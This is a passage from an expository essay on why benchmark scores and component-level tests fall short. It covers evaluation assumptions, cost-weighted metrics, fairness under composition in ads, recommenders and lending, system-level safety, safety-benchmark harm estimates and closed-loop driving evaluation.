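The left-hand part means that one number can express everything a prediction does to a person, and the right-hand part means that evaluators can average these numbers over everybody. Putting unlike things on one scale can look strange when it is done openly, as in a fairness paper quoted by Hutchinson and colleagues that defines a variable as "the cost of detention in units of crime prevented". For the pantry app, the number would have to include the value to somebody of cooking without help. Averaging allows small benefits to many people to outweigh a severe harm to one. If the average is over photographs rather than people, someone who takes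 fifty a day also counts fifty times as much as someone who takes one.

The fifth assumption is that all failures are equivalent. A correct answer is worth 1 and any wrong answer is worth 0, which the indicator function $\mathbb{1}$ expresses:

$$\text{Utility}(\hat{y}, y) \approx \mathbb{1}(\hat{y} = y)$$

The average of these ones and zeros is the share of correct answers, so the expected utility from the previous step becomes $P(\hat{y} = y)$, the probability that the model is right. Under this measure, confusing two shapes of pasta counts as much as mistaking a food that contains peanuts for one that does not. If the model predicts a quantity instead of a category, the usual metrics depend only on the size of the error, so a guess ten too high counts the same as one ten too low.

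Finally, evaluators assume test data validity. They cannot observe the model's accuracy in the ecosystem, so they use its accuracy on a test set, whose predictions and answers carry a prime:

$$P(\hat{y} = y) \approx P(\hat{y}' = y')$$

Photographs taken by blind people may be blurred or badly framed, and a test set of tidy product pictures would not show how well the model works on them. The photographs may also change after the app is released, partly because of the app itself. More generally, models lost accuracy on the rebuilt image benchmarks, which is evidence against the assumption that test data resemble the data a model receives in use.

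Joined together, the six approximations give

$$\text{Understand}(\text{Model} + \text{Ecosystem}) \approx P(\hat{y}' = y')$$

and the question of whether an app would be good for blind cooks has become the question of how many test photographs it labelled correctly.

Hutchinson and colleagues argue that more careful evaluations still make most of the six assumptions, although hardly anyone would defend all six at once. Some robustness tests use data from a new source, which removes only the assumption of test data validity. Some fairness tests compare recall, the share of qualified applicants whom a model accepts, across groups. These tests drop the assumptions of input myopia and equivalent failures but keep the other four, so they still leave out the recruiters.

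### What equal errors cost

The assumption that all failures are equivalent is probably the most obviously flawed of the six, and consequentialists object to it as much as anyone. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) starts from the view that an evaluation should reflect what happens when people act on a classifier's answers, and shows that accuracy rarely does.

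Take a test that answers yes or no. Let $FP$ be the share of all cases that are false alarms and $FN$ the share that are misses. If a false alarm costs $c$ and a miss costs $1 - c$, the average cost, or regret, is

$$R(c) = c \cdot FP + (1 - c) \cdot FN$$

When $c$ is one half, regret is half the error rate, and so

$$\text{Accuracy} = 1 - 2R(\tfrac{1}{2})$$

Ranking models by accuracy therefore amounts to ranking them by cost on the assumption that a miss and a false alarm are equally bad.

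Suppose 1,000 people take each of two cancer tests, and each test makes 50 errors, so both are 95% accurate. The first gives 40 false alarms and misses 10 cancers, while the second gives 10 false alarms and misses 40. If missing a cancer is nine times as bad as a false alarm, then $c$ is 0.1, and the second test's regret is 0.037, almost three times the first test's 0.013.

Flores and colleagues also used a language model to survey the metrics in 2,610 papers from three conferences in 2024. For yes-or-no classifiers, accuracy was the most common metric at ICML, a large machine learning conference, and at FAccT, the fairness conference where Hutchinson and colleagues had presented their critique two years earlier. Its share was over 50% at both. AUC was more common than accuracy at CHIL, a health conference.

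The harm an error does can depend on which label is mistaken for which, as well as on whether something was missed. *Safety-oriented sidewalk and road segmentation for smartphone-based assistive navigation* (2026) concerns software that labels each part of a phone camera's picture. If the software labels road as sidewalk, it makes a dangerous place look safe. Mislabeling a background object mostly just makes the description of the scene less accurate, but overall accuracy counts both mistakes equally.

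### Two pedestrian detectors

Input myopia is harder to notice. Suppose two detectors, A and B, each classify 10,000 photographs taken from a car as either containing a pedestrian or not. Each misses pedestrians in 200 photographs and makes no other errors, so both are 98% accurate.

| What the photograph shows | Photographs | Errors by A | Errors by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person crossing the road | 1,000 | 10 (1%) | 150 (15%) |
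| A person on the sidewalk | 4,000 | 190 (4.75%) | 50 (1.25%) |
| Nobody | 5,000 | 0 | 0 |
| All photographs | 10,000 | 200 (2%) | 200 (2%) |

B misses fifteen times as many people who are crossing the road. Input myopia hides this because the person's position is part of the input, while the correct answer is "pedestrian" wherever the person stands. A disaggregated evaluation, here a miss rate for each position, reveals the difference. Reporting misses and false alarms separately would not help, since all of the errors are misses.

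If the labels had distinguished people crossing from people on the sidewalk, $Y$ would contain the position, and the assumption of equivalent failures would hide the difference instead. A confusion matrix, a table showing which labels each detector mistakes for which others, would then reveal it. Neither table shows how many people a car would hit, because that also depends on the car's speed, brakes and other sensors.

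Real detectors can differ in much the same way. In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025) trained four kinds of detector eleven times each on CityPersons, a benchmark of street scenes. The standard score is the miss rate, averaged over several levels of false alarms, for pedestrians who are at least 65% visible and at least 50 pixels tall.

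They also scored the detectors on clearly visible pedestrians within 22 metres, which they calculated as the braking distance for an automatic emergency stop at 30 kilometres an hour. Of the false alarms, they counted only those unrelated to any real pedestrian, since these would disrupt a car the most. The test set had 348 of these nearby pedestrians and 1,269 clearly visible ones farther away, so the distant ones dominated the standard score.

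| Detector | Standard miss rate | Miss rate for nearby pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| BGC-HRNet-w32 | 9.1% | 1.6% |
| MDLA-UP-34 | 10.5% | 2.8% |
| CSP-ResNet-50 | 11.0% | 2.2% |
| FPN-ResNet-50 | 11.6% | 1.9% |

The detector with the best standard score was also the best at close range, but the other three reversed their order. Some of the gaps could be due to chance, though the detector ranked second on the standard score was fairly clearly the worst at close range.

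Even so, Feifel and colleagues' results do not show which detector is safest. With the detectors set to report anything they were at least 1% confident about, all eleven versions of MDLA-UP-34 found every nearby pedestrian, while four versions of FPN-ResNet-50 missed at least one. That setting also produces more false alarms, so the choice depends on how many the rest of the car can tolerate. Disaggregating the results recovers information that input myopia discards, but the evaluation still leaves out the rest of the car.

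### When a score is enough for a decision

Mansouri and Arai (2026), in *Deployment-complete benchmarking*, give a general test for whether a score contains enough information. Let $E(s)$ be the evidence that a benchmark records about a candidate $s$, and let $D(s)$ be the right decision about it. The evidence is sufficient only if some rule $\phi$ gives the right decision from the evidence alone:

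$$D(s) = \phi(E(s)) \quad \text{for every candidate } s$$

No rule can always make the right decision from the evidence alone if two candidates have the same evidence but call for different decisions. For example, a carmaker might know only that detectors A and B are each 98% accurate, when it should accept A and reject B. Any further statistics computed from that evidence would be identical for both detectors, so somebody has to record something new, such as where each person was standing.

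New evidence has a cost, as one of Mansouri and Arai's examples shows. They used the results of seven toxicity tests on chemical compounds to predict the result of an eighth, and were wrong about 1.19% of the compounds. When they predicted only the clear cases and looked up the eighth result for the rest, the error rate fell to 0.027%. But fewer than 1% of the compounds were clear cases, so this meant using the eighth test for nearly all of them. They estimated that this would be worthwhile only if a test cost less than about 1.2% of what a wrong decision cost. Avoiding a missed pedestrian would easily justify the cost of a few more labels, but for many other uses someone has to decide how much more testing is worth paying for, and who should pay.

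### The division of labour

Researchers can accept all of this and answer that judging applications is not their job. A paper on a learning algorithm makes no claim about hiring or driving, and few algorithm designers know how a particular employer recruits. Conference checklists give this view some support. ACL Rolling Review, which organises peer review for language processing conferences, says in its checklist item on potential risks that it expects many papers to be "foundational research". NeurIPS (2022), a leading machine learning conference, used the same phrase in its checklist.

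Component tests are necessary even when people run other tests. If an employer's process rejects too many qualified women, separate tests of the model, the filter and the recruiters can help locate the fault. It is also far better to learn that a detector misses people crossing the road by testing it on photographs than by using it in a car.

The argument is particularly strong for general-purpose models, whose developers cannot know every setting in which people will use them. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (2024) argues that nobody can make such a language model fair across many contexts, because fairness requirements differ between populations and uses. A better test before release could not settle whether the model is fair across those contexts.

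Hutchinson and colleagues would accept much of this, since their complaint is about people who borrow research methods uncritically when they build applications. Freiesleben and Zezulka express the condition for using a score more widely in a short formula. If $M(F)$ is the benchmark's measurement of a set of models $F$, $A$ is a set of further assumptions and $I$ is the conclusion somebody wants to draw, then

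$$M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I$$

The measurement supports the conclusion only together with the assumptions, $A$. Anyone who wants to conclude that a screener will treat an employer's applicants fairly has to state $A$, look for evidence for and against it, and narrow the conclusion if the evidence is weak. Hutchinson and colleagues' six assumptions are one possible $A$, but they are implausible for most uses that affect people.

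The division of labour therefore works if somebody does the second job. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes a method for software teams that have already used leaderboards to draw up a shortlist. The team runs each shortlisted model inside a complete reference application and measures how it behaves. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) recommends its benchmark for comparing candidates before a purchase and for checking that nothing has got worse after an update, but warns that the benchmark does not certify anything as safe or ready for use.

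Even shortlisting models requires a ranking that holds for the new task. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025) confirmed that rankings of 61 language models across 24 benchmarks often conflict unless every model first gets the same training for the task. A team that plans to use a model without further training may therefore leave the best candidate off its shortlist.

Some practitioners are cautious about treating benchmark scores as evidence of fitness for use. For *More than Marketing?* (2024), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States who had used benchmarks at work or decided not to. Researchers generally accepted a better score as success, but people who worked on products or policy wanted more evidence before a launch. They could reject a model because of a low score, but would not approve one on a high score alone. One described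 feeling "very nervous" when colleagues called a model launchable because of a benchmark.

This is encouraging, but nearly all of the interviewees research, build or study AI, so the study provides little evidence about a human resources department buying its first screening tool. Hardy and colleagues also cite a study of five AI tools in an American hospital, none of which met the expectations created by their measured accuracy. A buyer who takes a research score to mean that a tool is fit for use is making all six assumptions, probably without knowing it, and the researcher who published the score has no chance to object.

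The reply also fails when everyone assumes that somebody else is testing the application. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) notes that most public benchmarks test models, so teams that build applications have to write their own tests from scratch and duplicate one another's work. A small employer may not have anyone who could write them. People further up the supply chain don't always see testing the application as their responsibility either. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes interviews by Widder and Nafus in which engineers took responsibility only for the components they directly controlled. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) calls the result a "nobody's fault" environment, in which each company can plausibly blame another.

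An employer who is willing to do the testing may still lack the necessary knowledge. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why the final user of a system may be unaware of its risks:

- A supplier knows about a risk but keeps it confidential.
- A supplier has created a risk without noticing.
- The risk comes from the way several suppliers' technologies interact, and appears only in use.

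A model's developer could fix the first of these by publishing what it knows and reduce the second by testing more, without knowing anything about a particular employer. Only the third has to wait until somebody has put the system together. The division of labour therefore excuses a researcher who has published a learning algorithm more than it excuses a company that sells a model and advertises its score.

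## Why fair components can make an unfair system

It was easy to suspect the filter in the hiring example, because it removed four times as many women as men. But replacing components like that one does not guarantee a fair system. Dwork and Ilvento (2018) proved in *Fairness Under Composition* that a system can treat people unfairly even when every component is fair on its own.

Most of their results concern individual fairness, and they assume that how similar any two people are for the task is already known. The failures they found therefore come only from combining the components.

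### Two advertisers and one space

Suppose two advertisers want the only ad space on a web page. One sells household goods and the other is hiring. Each uses a classifier, a program that outputs yes or no, to decide whether to bid for a visitor. If both bid, the household goods advertiser wins because it pays more.

Visitors $u$ and $v$ are equally qualified for the job, but $u$ is much more likely to buy household goods. Let $p_u$ and $p_v$ be the chances that the household advertiser bids for them, and $p'_u$ and $p'_v$ the chances that the job advertiser does. A visitor sees the job only if the household advertiser stays out, so the two chances of seeing it are

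$$(1-p_u)\,p'_u \qquad \text{and} \qquad (1-p_v)\,p'_v$$

and the difference between them is

$$p'_u - p'_v + p_v p'_v - p_u p'_u$$

Since $u$ and $v$ are equally qualified, a fair job advertiser bids for each with the same probability $p'$. The difference is then $p'(p_v - p_u)$, which is zero only if the job advertiser never bids or the household advertiser treats $u$ and $v$ alike.

If $p_u$ is 0.8, $p_v$ is 0.2 and $p'$ is 0.5, then $u$ sees the job ad with a chance of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 and $v$ with a chance of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. So $v$ is four times as likely to see the ad, although the two are equally qualified. Yet the job advertiser treated them identically, and the household advertiser had a legitimate reason to treat them differently, because they want to buy different things.

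Dwork and Ilvento's Theorem 1 generalizes this to any two tasks for which at least some people are neither identical nor completely different. Whatever rule settles ties, some classifiers for the two tasks are individually fair in isolation but unfair when they compete. A gentler rule may only reduce the problem. For example, if the website tosses a coin whenever both advertisers bid, $u$ has a 0.30 chance of seeing the job and $v$ has a 0.45 chance.

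The theorem does not establish how often this happens, so Dwork and Ilvento simulated groups of 100 students, each of whom could be invited to a seminar or to a free pizza lunch at the same hour, but not both. The classifier for each event was fair in isolation. When the seminar always took precedence, the pizza invitations broke the fairness condition for 23% of pairs of students. When a coin toss decided which event took precedence, the violations were smaller but affected both events, at 20.5% of pairs for pizza and 14% for the seminar. The simulation shows that the problem is easy to produce, but it does not measure how common the problem is on real websites.

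### Equal rates and unequal chances

Group fairness can fail in a similar way when people have several chances at the same thing. Suppose two schools each admit half of the applicants from group A and half of those from group B. Every applicant in A has a 50% chance at each school, and the schools decide independently. In B, half of the applicants are certain to get into both schools and the rest have no chance at either. The shares who get in somewhere are

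$$A:\; 1-(1-0.5)^2 = 75\% \qquad\qquad B:\; \tfrac{1}{2}(1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0) = 50\%$$

Each school's own figures show perfectly equal admission rates. The difference appears only when somebody puts the two schools' lists together.

Dwork and Ilvento give a milder example, in which 93.75% of one group and 87.5% of the other get at least one acceptance. They regard that failure as something of a technicality, because the second chance brought individuals' chances of acceptance closer together. That reasoning does not apply to the two schools, where an applicant in A moves from 50% to 75% while the unlucky half of B stays at zero.

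The gap between two students' chances of admission can widen even when both apply to the same colleges. If one student has a 50% chance at each of two colleges and another has a 1% chance at each, their chances of getting into at least one are 75% and about 2%, so the gap grows from 49 points to 73. It eventually closes as students apply to more colleges, but slowly. For students with chances of 50% and 10%, the gap doesn't fall below the original 40 points until each has applied to nine colleges.

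If a set of colleges is fair taken together and gives everyone at least an even chance of at least one acceptance, adding another fair college that also gives everyone at least an even chance of admission cannot make the set unfair.

Sometimes people need several favorable decisions, as when a student needs both a college place and the money to attend. Suppose a college's budget requires it to fill half of its ten places with students who can pay full tuition. Five applicants can pay, 25 cannot, and the two groups have the same range of ability. All five who can pay get in, while the other 25 compete for the remaining five places and have an average chance of 20%. No admissions procedure can be individually fair under that budget.

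An advertiser who notices unequal rates may also correct them in a way that hides the problem. Suppose 100 men and 100 women are qualified for a job, but 40 of the women are new mothers, and the household advertiser always outbids everyone for them. If the job advertiser reaches half of the other people, it reaches 50 men and 30 women. It might then raise its bids for women until it reaches 50 of the 60 who are not new mothers. The rates for men and women are now equal, but no new mother sees the job. The advertiser may be unable to discover this because the law may forbid it to collect data on who is a parent.

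### A repair and what it costs

Dwork and Ilvento propose a simple repair called RandomizeThenClassify. The website picks one advertiser at random before it considers who the visitor is, and runs only that advertiser's classifier. If the answer is no, the space stays empty. When the website picks the job advertiser with chance $t$, the gap between two visitors is

$$t\,p'_u - t\,p'_v = t\,(p'_u - p'_v)$$

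This gap is never larger than the one the job advertiser's own classifier allowed. In the example, when $t$ is one half, $u$ and $v$ each have a 0.25 chance of seeing the job. The repair also preserves group fairness, and the advertisers do not have to retrain anything or share information.

The repair leaves some advertising space empty. In the example, the expected total number of advertisements the two visitors see falls from 1.5 to 1. In the simulation with the students, the repair cut the total value of the invitations, by the organisers' measures, by about 50%. Making each classifier more lenient to compensate reduced the loss to about 40%. A company that depends on selling advertisements would presumably need a strong reason to accept such a loss.

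The job advertiser could also correct for what happens before its turn. It reaches $u$ only 20% of the time and $v$ 80% of the time. If it knows these rates, it can keep its chance of bidding for $u$ at 50% and lower its chance for $v$ to 12.5%. Each then has a 10% chance of seeing the job.

An auditor who tested this job classifier alone would find that it favours one of two equally qualified people by four to one, and would probably demand a correction, which would make the system unfair again. A component test can therefore raise a false alarm as well as miss a real problem, so Dwork and Ilvento conclude that nobody can safely call a system fair or unfair from such tests alone.

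This second repair does not help $u$ and only takes chances away from $v$. Even if the job advertiser bid for $u$ every time, neither person could have more than a 20% chance without making the system unfair. The repair also requires knowing how often each kind of visitor gets through, which a competing advertiser has little reason to reveal.

### The job advertisement that more men saw

Something much like the two-advertiser example has happened on Facebook. Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, used a field test in 191 countries to study an advertisement for careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. They found that over 20% more men than women saw the advertisement, although the advertiser had asked for it to go to both. The difference was largest among people aged 25 to 54, for whom a career advertisement is likely to matter most.

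Lambrecht and Tucker attribute the difference to price. Many advertisers want to reach younger women, which raises the price of showing them advertisements, so an algorithm that minimizes the cost per view will tend to favor men. A small price difference was enough. According to Scientific American's *Science Career Ads Are Disproportionately Seen by Men*, a click cost around 12 cents for either sex, and showing the advertisement to women cost only a tiny fraction of a cent more. Lambrecht and Tucker found the same pattern on other major platforms.

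Price may not explain every case. The Intercept (2021) reported on later research that also found skewed delivery on Facebook, and suggested that the algorithm might learn from who had clicked on similar advertisements before. If so, the delivery algorithm is itself biased, which explains the result without a theorem about composition. If competition is the cause, the skew would remain even if every advertiser passed a fairness test. The remedies also differ, because retraining the delivery algorithm on better data would not make women cheaper to reach.

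Lambrecht and Tucker measured what happened to real people when a system was in use, which few of the studies discussed so far have done. They counted who saw the advertisement, but not who applied or got a job.

### Recommendations built from several models

Recommender systems, which choose the videos or products a person sees, often multiply the scores of several models. In *Practical Compositional Fairness*, Wang, Thain and colleagues (2019) use an example with four books and two models to show how this can produce unfair results. One model predicts how likely a reader is to click on a book, and the other predicts how highly a reader who clicks will rate it.

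| Author | Click score | Rating score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-white | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| Non-white | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| White | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.06 |
| White | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 |

Each model ranks one non-white author first, another last, and the two white authors in the middle, so each gives the groups equal exposure. Multiplying the two models' scores favors books with two middling scores, so both white authors rank highest in the combined list.

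The researchers, who worked at Google, then examined a large recommender in real use, which combined a prediction of clicks with two predictions of user satisfaction. To measure fairness, they took pairs of items, one from each of two groups, where a user had clicked on only one, and calculated how often the system ranked the clicked item higher. It ranked the clicked item higher 58.6% of the time when that item came from the first group and 74.1% when it came from the second, a gap of 15.5 points.

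The researchers simulated fixing each model by adjusting its scores until it had no gap of its own, then recalculated the gap for the whole system. Later, they retrained the models with a penalty for unfairness. The system learns continuously, so the data had changed slightly between the two tests.

| Models corrected | Gap in the simulation | Gap after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5 points | not reported |
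| Clicks only | 9.4 | 8.0 |
| First satisfaction model only | 7.4 | 8.8 |
| Second satisfaction model only | 12.1 | 6.7 |
| All | 2.2 | 1.3 |

Separate teams could therefore remove most of the unfairness by each testing and correcting their own model. The theory allows the system to have a gap even when every model's gap is exactly zero, but in the simulation that gap was small, at 2.2 points.

The result depended on how the models' scores were related. Most of the scores were correlated, which made it easier for fair components to form a fair system. In an experiment with artificial data, correcting both components removed nearly all of a large gap when their scores were independent. When one group's two scores moved in opposite directions, as with the books, the same correction removed only about half of the gap. A developer cannot tell from the components' fairness scores which case applies.

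### Adding people or more models

A risk score can also be one component of a system in which a judge or recruiter makes the decision. In Ben Green and Yiling Chen's 2019 online experiment, *Disparate Interactions*, members of the public predicted how risky criminal defendants were. Seeing an algorithm's score led them to predict higher risk for black defendants and lower risk for white ones. A score could satisfy any of the usual fairness criteria and still have this effect, because people respond to it differently depending on the defendant's race. The participants were not judges, so the size of the effect in a courtroom may be quite different.

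Developers now also combine language models. *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems* (2025) simulated 20 systems, each made of three different models that discussed cases from well-known datasets on income and credit. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Mistral Nemo each had a bias score of 0.115 or lower, but the system they formed scored above 0.13. This increase is modest, but it means that a system can be more biased than its most biased member. Another system was less biased than any of its members.

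*Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) put biased instructions into the prompts of agents in three pipelines. The bias spread between agents and sometimes grew, shifting decisions in ways that tests of single agents did not account for. Adding a machine learning model to arbitrate between the agents helped to a limited extent. The experiment used only two datasets and one wording of the biased instructions for each direction of bias, and it treated gender as binary. Neither study involved people whose income or credit depended on the results, so both tested products rather than systems in use.

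Unfairness can also arise across organisations that never deal with each other. Suppose five employers each interview half of the qualified applicants. If they judge independently, only about 3% of qualified applicants get no interview. If all five buy the same screening model and set the same threshold, they reject the same people, and 50% get no interview. Like group B in the school example, these applicants are accepted everywhere or nowhere. Each employer's own figures are the same in both cases.

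Real employers would fall somewhere in between, because their jobs and recruiters differ. In *Picking on the Same Person?* (2022), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues tested for the effect on standard fairness datasets. They found that models trained on the same data reliably gave people more uniform outcomes, but the results were mixed when models shared only a general-purpose base model. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) adds that small amounts of unfairness, each tolerable in one system, can accumulate if several systems disadvantage the same people. It calls the way fairness guarantees combine across systems "little-understood".

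### A fair loan that does harm later

Decisions also combine over time, because the outcome of one decision changes the information used to make the next. Lydia Liu, Moritz Hardt and three colleagues studied this in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018), using a model of lending in which repaying a loan raises the borrower's credit score and defaulting lowers it.

Suppose a group has 100 applicants. Forty have a 90% chance of repaying, and the other 60 have a 40% chance. Repayment adds 10 points to a credit score and default subtracts 20. If the bank lends only to the first 40, each of them gains on average

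$$0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 20 = 7 \text{ points}$$

and the average score of the whole group rises by 2.8. Now suppose a rule requires the bank to approve the same share of this group as of another group, where it approves 80%. It has to lend to 40 more people, who each change on average by

$$0.4 \times 10 - 0.6 \times 20 = -8 \text{ points}$$

The group's average score falls by 0.4, so a rule meant to help its members will make it harder for them to borrow next time.

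Equal approval rates are not always harmful. If the other group's approval rate were 60%, the average score in the example would still rise, by 1.2 points. Liu and colleagues found that the same fairness rule can help a group, harm it or leave it unchanged, depending on how its members' chances of repayment are distributed. They also found that the rule does better when the bank's scores underestimate the group. Moreover, a credit score reflects only part of a person's welfare, and a loan may be worth having despite some risk of default. A test that compares approval rates on the day of the decision cannot distinguish these cases.

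### What component tests are still good for

Testing components is still useful. Theorem 1 shows only that some fair classifiers combine unfairly, and the formula behind it indicates when to worry. In the two-advertiser example, the gap is $p'(p_v - p_u)$, so the household advertiser causes little unfairness in the job advertiser's results if it treats equally qualified people almost alike.

Component tests still need to be compared with a measurement of the whole system. Wang, Thain and colleagues had to measure the gap for the whole system to know that correcting the components had worked. They warn that if two components are biased in opposite directions, repairing one of them makes the system less fair. A component test also has to measure something relevant, and some bias metrics for language models fail to predict bias in applications.

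Fairness research has mostly concentrated on components. In *Can Fairness be Automated?*, Weerts, Pfisterer and colleagues (2023) write that the vast majority of the literature deals with algorithms applied while a model is being built, although harm can arise at any stage. For *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2019) interviewed 35 people from 25 product teams at ten large companies. Teams that built chatbots, search engines and tutoring software, which users interact with at length, asked for ways to audit the fairness of the whole system.

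The simulated repair at Google is one such method, and it takes fairly little work because it shows which component to correct before anyone retrains a model. But Google had the scores from all three models in its recommender. A company advertising jobs on another company's platform cannot run the same test, because it does not know which users the other advertisers are bidding for.

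## Why safety depends on the whole system

Safety engineers knew about the problem of composition long before machine learning researchers did. According to Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, accidents can arise from interactions among parts that each work as specified. Testing the parts separately will not prevent such accidents, because no part is faulty.

Suppose a self-driving car's detector sometimes fails to detect a pedestrian for a fraction of a second. Its specification allows this, since rain and shadows make short gaps unavoidable. The planner, the software that decides when to brake, waits until the detector has tracked somebody continuously for one second, so that the car doesn't stop for every stray reflection. If the detector loses a pedestrian every 0.8 seconds, the planner restarts its count each time and the car never brakes. Both components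 would pass their own tests. Somebody has to compare the two specifications or test the whole car to find the hazard.

### What a model cannot know

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a related argument about language models. They focus on misuse, such as phishing, in which a criminal emails somebody to trick them into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email might mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click. Nothing in its text is malicious, and the model that writes it never sees the web page behind the link. A model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. Email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses are better defences.

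Narayanan and Kapoor think their argument applies less strongly to bias and accidents than to misuse. They agree that models should refuse to produce some things, such as child sexual abuse material, whatever the user's purpose. They also regard refusing to produce any nude images as a worthwhile tradeoff, although a model cannot determine whether the person shown has consented.

That last concession suggests that much depends on how many legitimate uses a restriction would block. A ban on emails would block millions of legitimate uses, and a ban on nudes would block far fewer. In his reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that choosing between them takes careful judgement in each case.

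When a widely released model could contain dangerous knowledge, there is a good case for addressing the risk in the model itself. A company that runs a model on its own computers can look for suspicious accounts. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this far easier than building safety into the model, because the company can judge a person's intentions better from hundreds of queries than from one. Once anyone can download the model, the company can no longer do this. But if it had left detailed instructions for making a pathogen more infectious out of the training data, downloaded copies would lack them too, and few legitimate users would notice.

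Narayanan and Kapoor answer that such information is already on the internet, and that most of a bioterrorist's questions would be about ordinary biology. A determined person could also retrain the model. The restriction may therefore only slow some people down, but it could still be worthwhile because it affects other users so little.

### From a failure rate to expected harm

Suppose people use a service $N$ times a day and a share $q$ of those uses is risky. If the model fails on a share $f$ of the risky uses, and each failure does an average amount of harm $s$, the expected harm per day is

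$$H = N \times q \times f \times s$$

A typical safety benchmark estimates only $f$. Suppose two services each handle 10 million requests a day and fail on 1% of risky requests. If 1 request in 1,000 is risky at the first service, it gets 10,000 risky requests and fails on 100 of them each day. If 1 in 10,000 is risky at the second, it gets 1,000 and fails on 10. The benchmark would rate the two models equally. But if the second service gives medical advice and its failures are 20 times as harmful on average, it does twice as much harm as the first, despite failing a tenth as often.

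The failure rate can also change in use, because people respond to refusals. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tries ten phrasings of a request has an almost 10% chance of succeeding at least once.

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) try such calculations with real data in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, a review of 210 safety benchmarks. They took the rate at which each of 20 language models failed to refuse each kind of harmful request on a benchmark called AIR 2024, and multiplied it by how common that kind of request was in WildChat, a collection of about a million real queries to chatbots. The results for GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, were as follows.

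| Kind of request | Refused on the benchmark | Share of real queries | Expected failures per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 81.1% | 0.05% | 9 |
| Hate and toxicity | 68.2% | 0.14% | 45 |
| Violence and extremism | 48.9% | 0.79% | 404 |
| Sexual content | 50.0% | 5.93% | 2,965 |

GPT-4o refused violent and sexual requests at almost the same rate, but it would fail on about seven times as many sexual requests because people make many more of them.

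Yu and colleagues write that this calibration preserves the ranking of the models, which is true within each category, but adding up the four categories can reverse the ranking. Claude 3 Opus refused 84.4% of the benchmark's requests and the smaller version of Llama 3 refused 70.9%. Yet on these figures Opus would fail about 2,000 times per 100,000 queries and Llama about 1,370 times, because Llama refused more of the sexual requests. The lower total does not make Llama safer, since it gives an erotic story the same weight as advice on committing violence.

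The estimates are rough because WildChat's users are not a representative sample of the public, and because a language model wrote most of the benchmark's requests, which may be easier or harder to refuse than real ones. Yu and colleagues therefore draw conclusions only about orders of magnitude.

Their second calculation adds severity. It estimates how much a platform with 1,000 daily users, each sending ten queries, might have to pay for copyright violations. They rounded most of the numbers to powers of ten:

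- In one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo failed on about 0.6% of copyright-related requests that used known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions. They rounded this to 1 in 100.
- About 1 in 100 real queries contained a jailbreak.
- About 1 in 1,000 violations leads to a court case, judging by 3,944 American federal cases a year against roughly 2 million takedown notices.
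- The platform handles about 3.65 million queries a year, or $10^{6.5}$.
- A typical award in 202 American cases was $31,591, or about $10^{4.5}$ dollars.

To multiply powers of ten, one adds their exponents. Here the sum is

$$4.5 + 6.5 - 3 - 2 - 2 = 4$$

which makes the estimate ten to the fourth power, or about $10,000 a year. With unusually small or large awards, two standard deviations from the typical one, the same calculation gives about $100 or $1 million.

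Even as a rough estimate, $10,000 is probably too low for an expected loss. The typical award is an average on a logarithmic scale, which gives little weight to rare, very large awards. Yu and colleagues chose it to describe normal conditions, but the ordinary average would be roughly ten times higher if awards follow a bell curve on that scale. The calculation also estimates the platform's payments rather than authors' losses. It leaves out 999 of every 1,000 violations because nobody sues over them, so a platform could lower the estimate by becoming harder to sue.

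Yu and colleagues attribute a deeper objection to Dobbe, that multiplying probabilities suits components that fail at random but may give false assurance when failures come from interactions. In the detector and planner example, neither component has a failure rate to put into the formula. Yu and colleagues reply that the same limitation applies in nuclear power and aviation, where engineers still use such estimates to find the largest risks, then add safety margins and separate hazard analyses. This seems a fair defence of the formula as one tool among several, but it also means that a low result is weak evidence of safety if nobody has looked for bad interactions.

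### When a car's steering changes what it sees

Driving is useful for checking how well model scores predict outcomes, because researchers can test the same model in two ways. In an open-loop (offline) test, the model is given a recording of someone else's driving and predicts what the driver did next. In a closed-loop test, the model steers, so each action changes its next input.

In an open-loop test, a small steering error to the left has little effect because the next image still comes from the middle of the lane. In a closed-loop test, the error moves the car left, where the view is less familiar to the model, and its next error may be larger. A model that wavers slightly to either side can have the same average error as one that always steers too far left, but only the second will leave the road.

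Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 models to steer in CARLA, a driving simulator, and tested them on trips through a town they had not seen in training. Two models had similar offline errors, but one crashed on every trip and the other completed most of them. The researchers also made 12 comparisons, each varying one feature of the models, such as the amount of training data. The model with the lowest squared error drove best in only 6 of the 12. Offline scores were much better predictors of driving performance when the test included images from cameras pointing to the sides, probably because these images resemble the view from a car that has drifted off course.

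Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) returned to the question in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*. They tested 82 models on 36 longer routes and counted collisions and traffic violations. They also proposed a metric that gives an error more weight where the model is uncertain. They estimated uncertainty by switching off random parts of the network several times and measuring how much its outputs varied.

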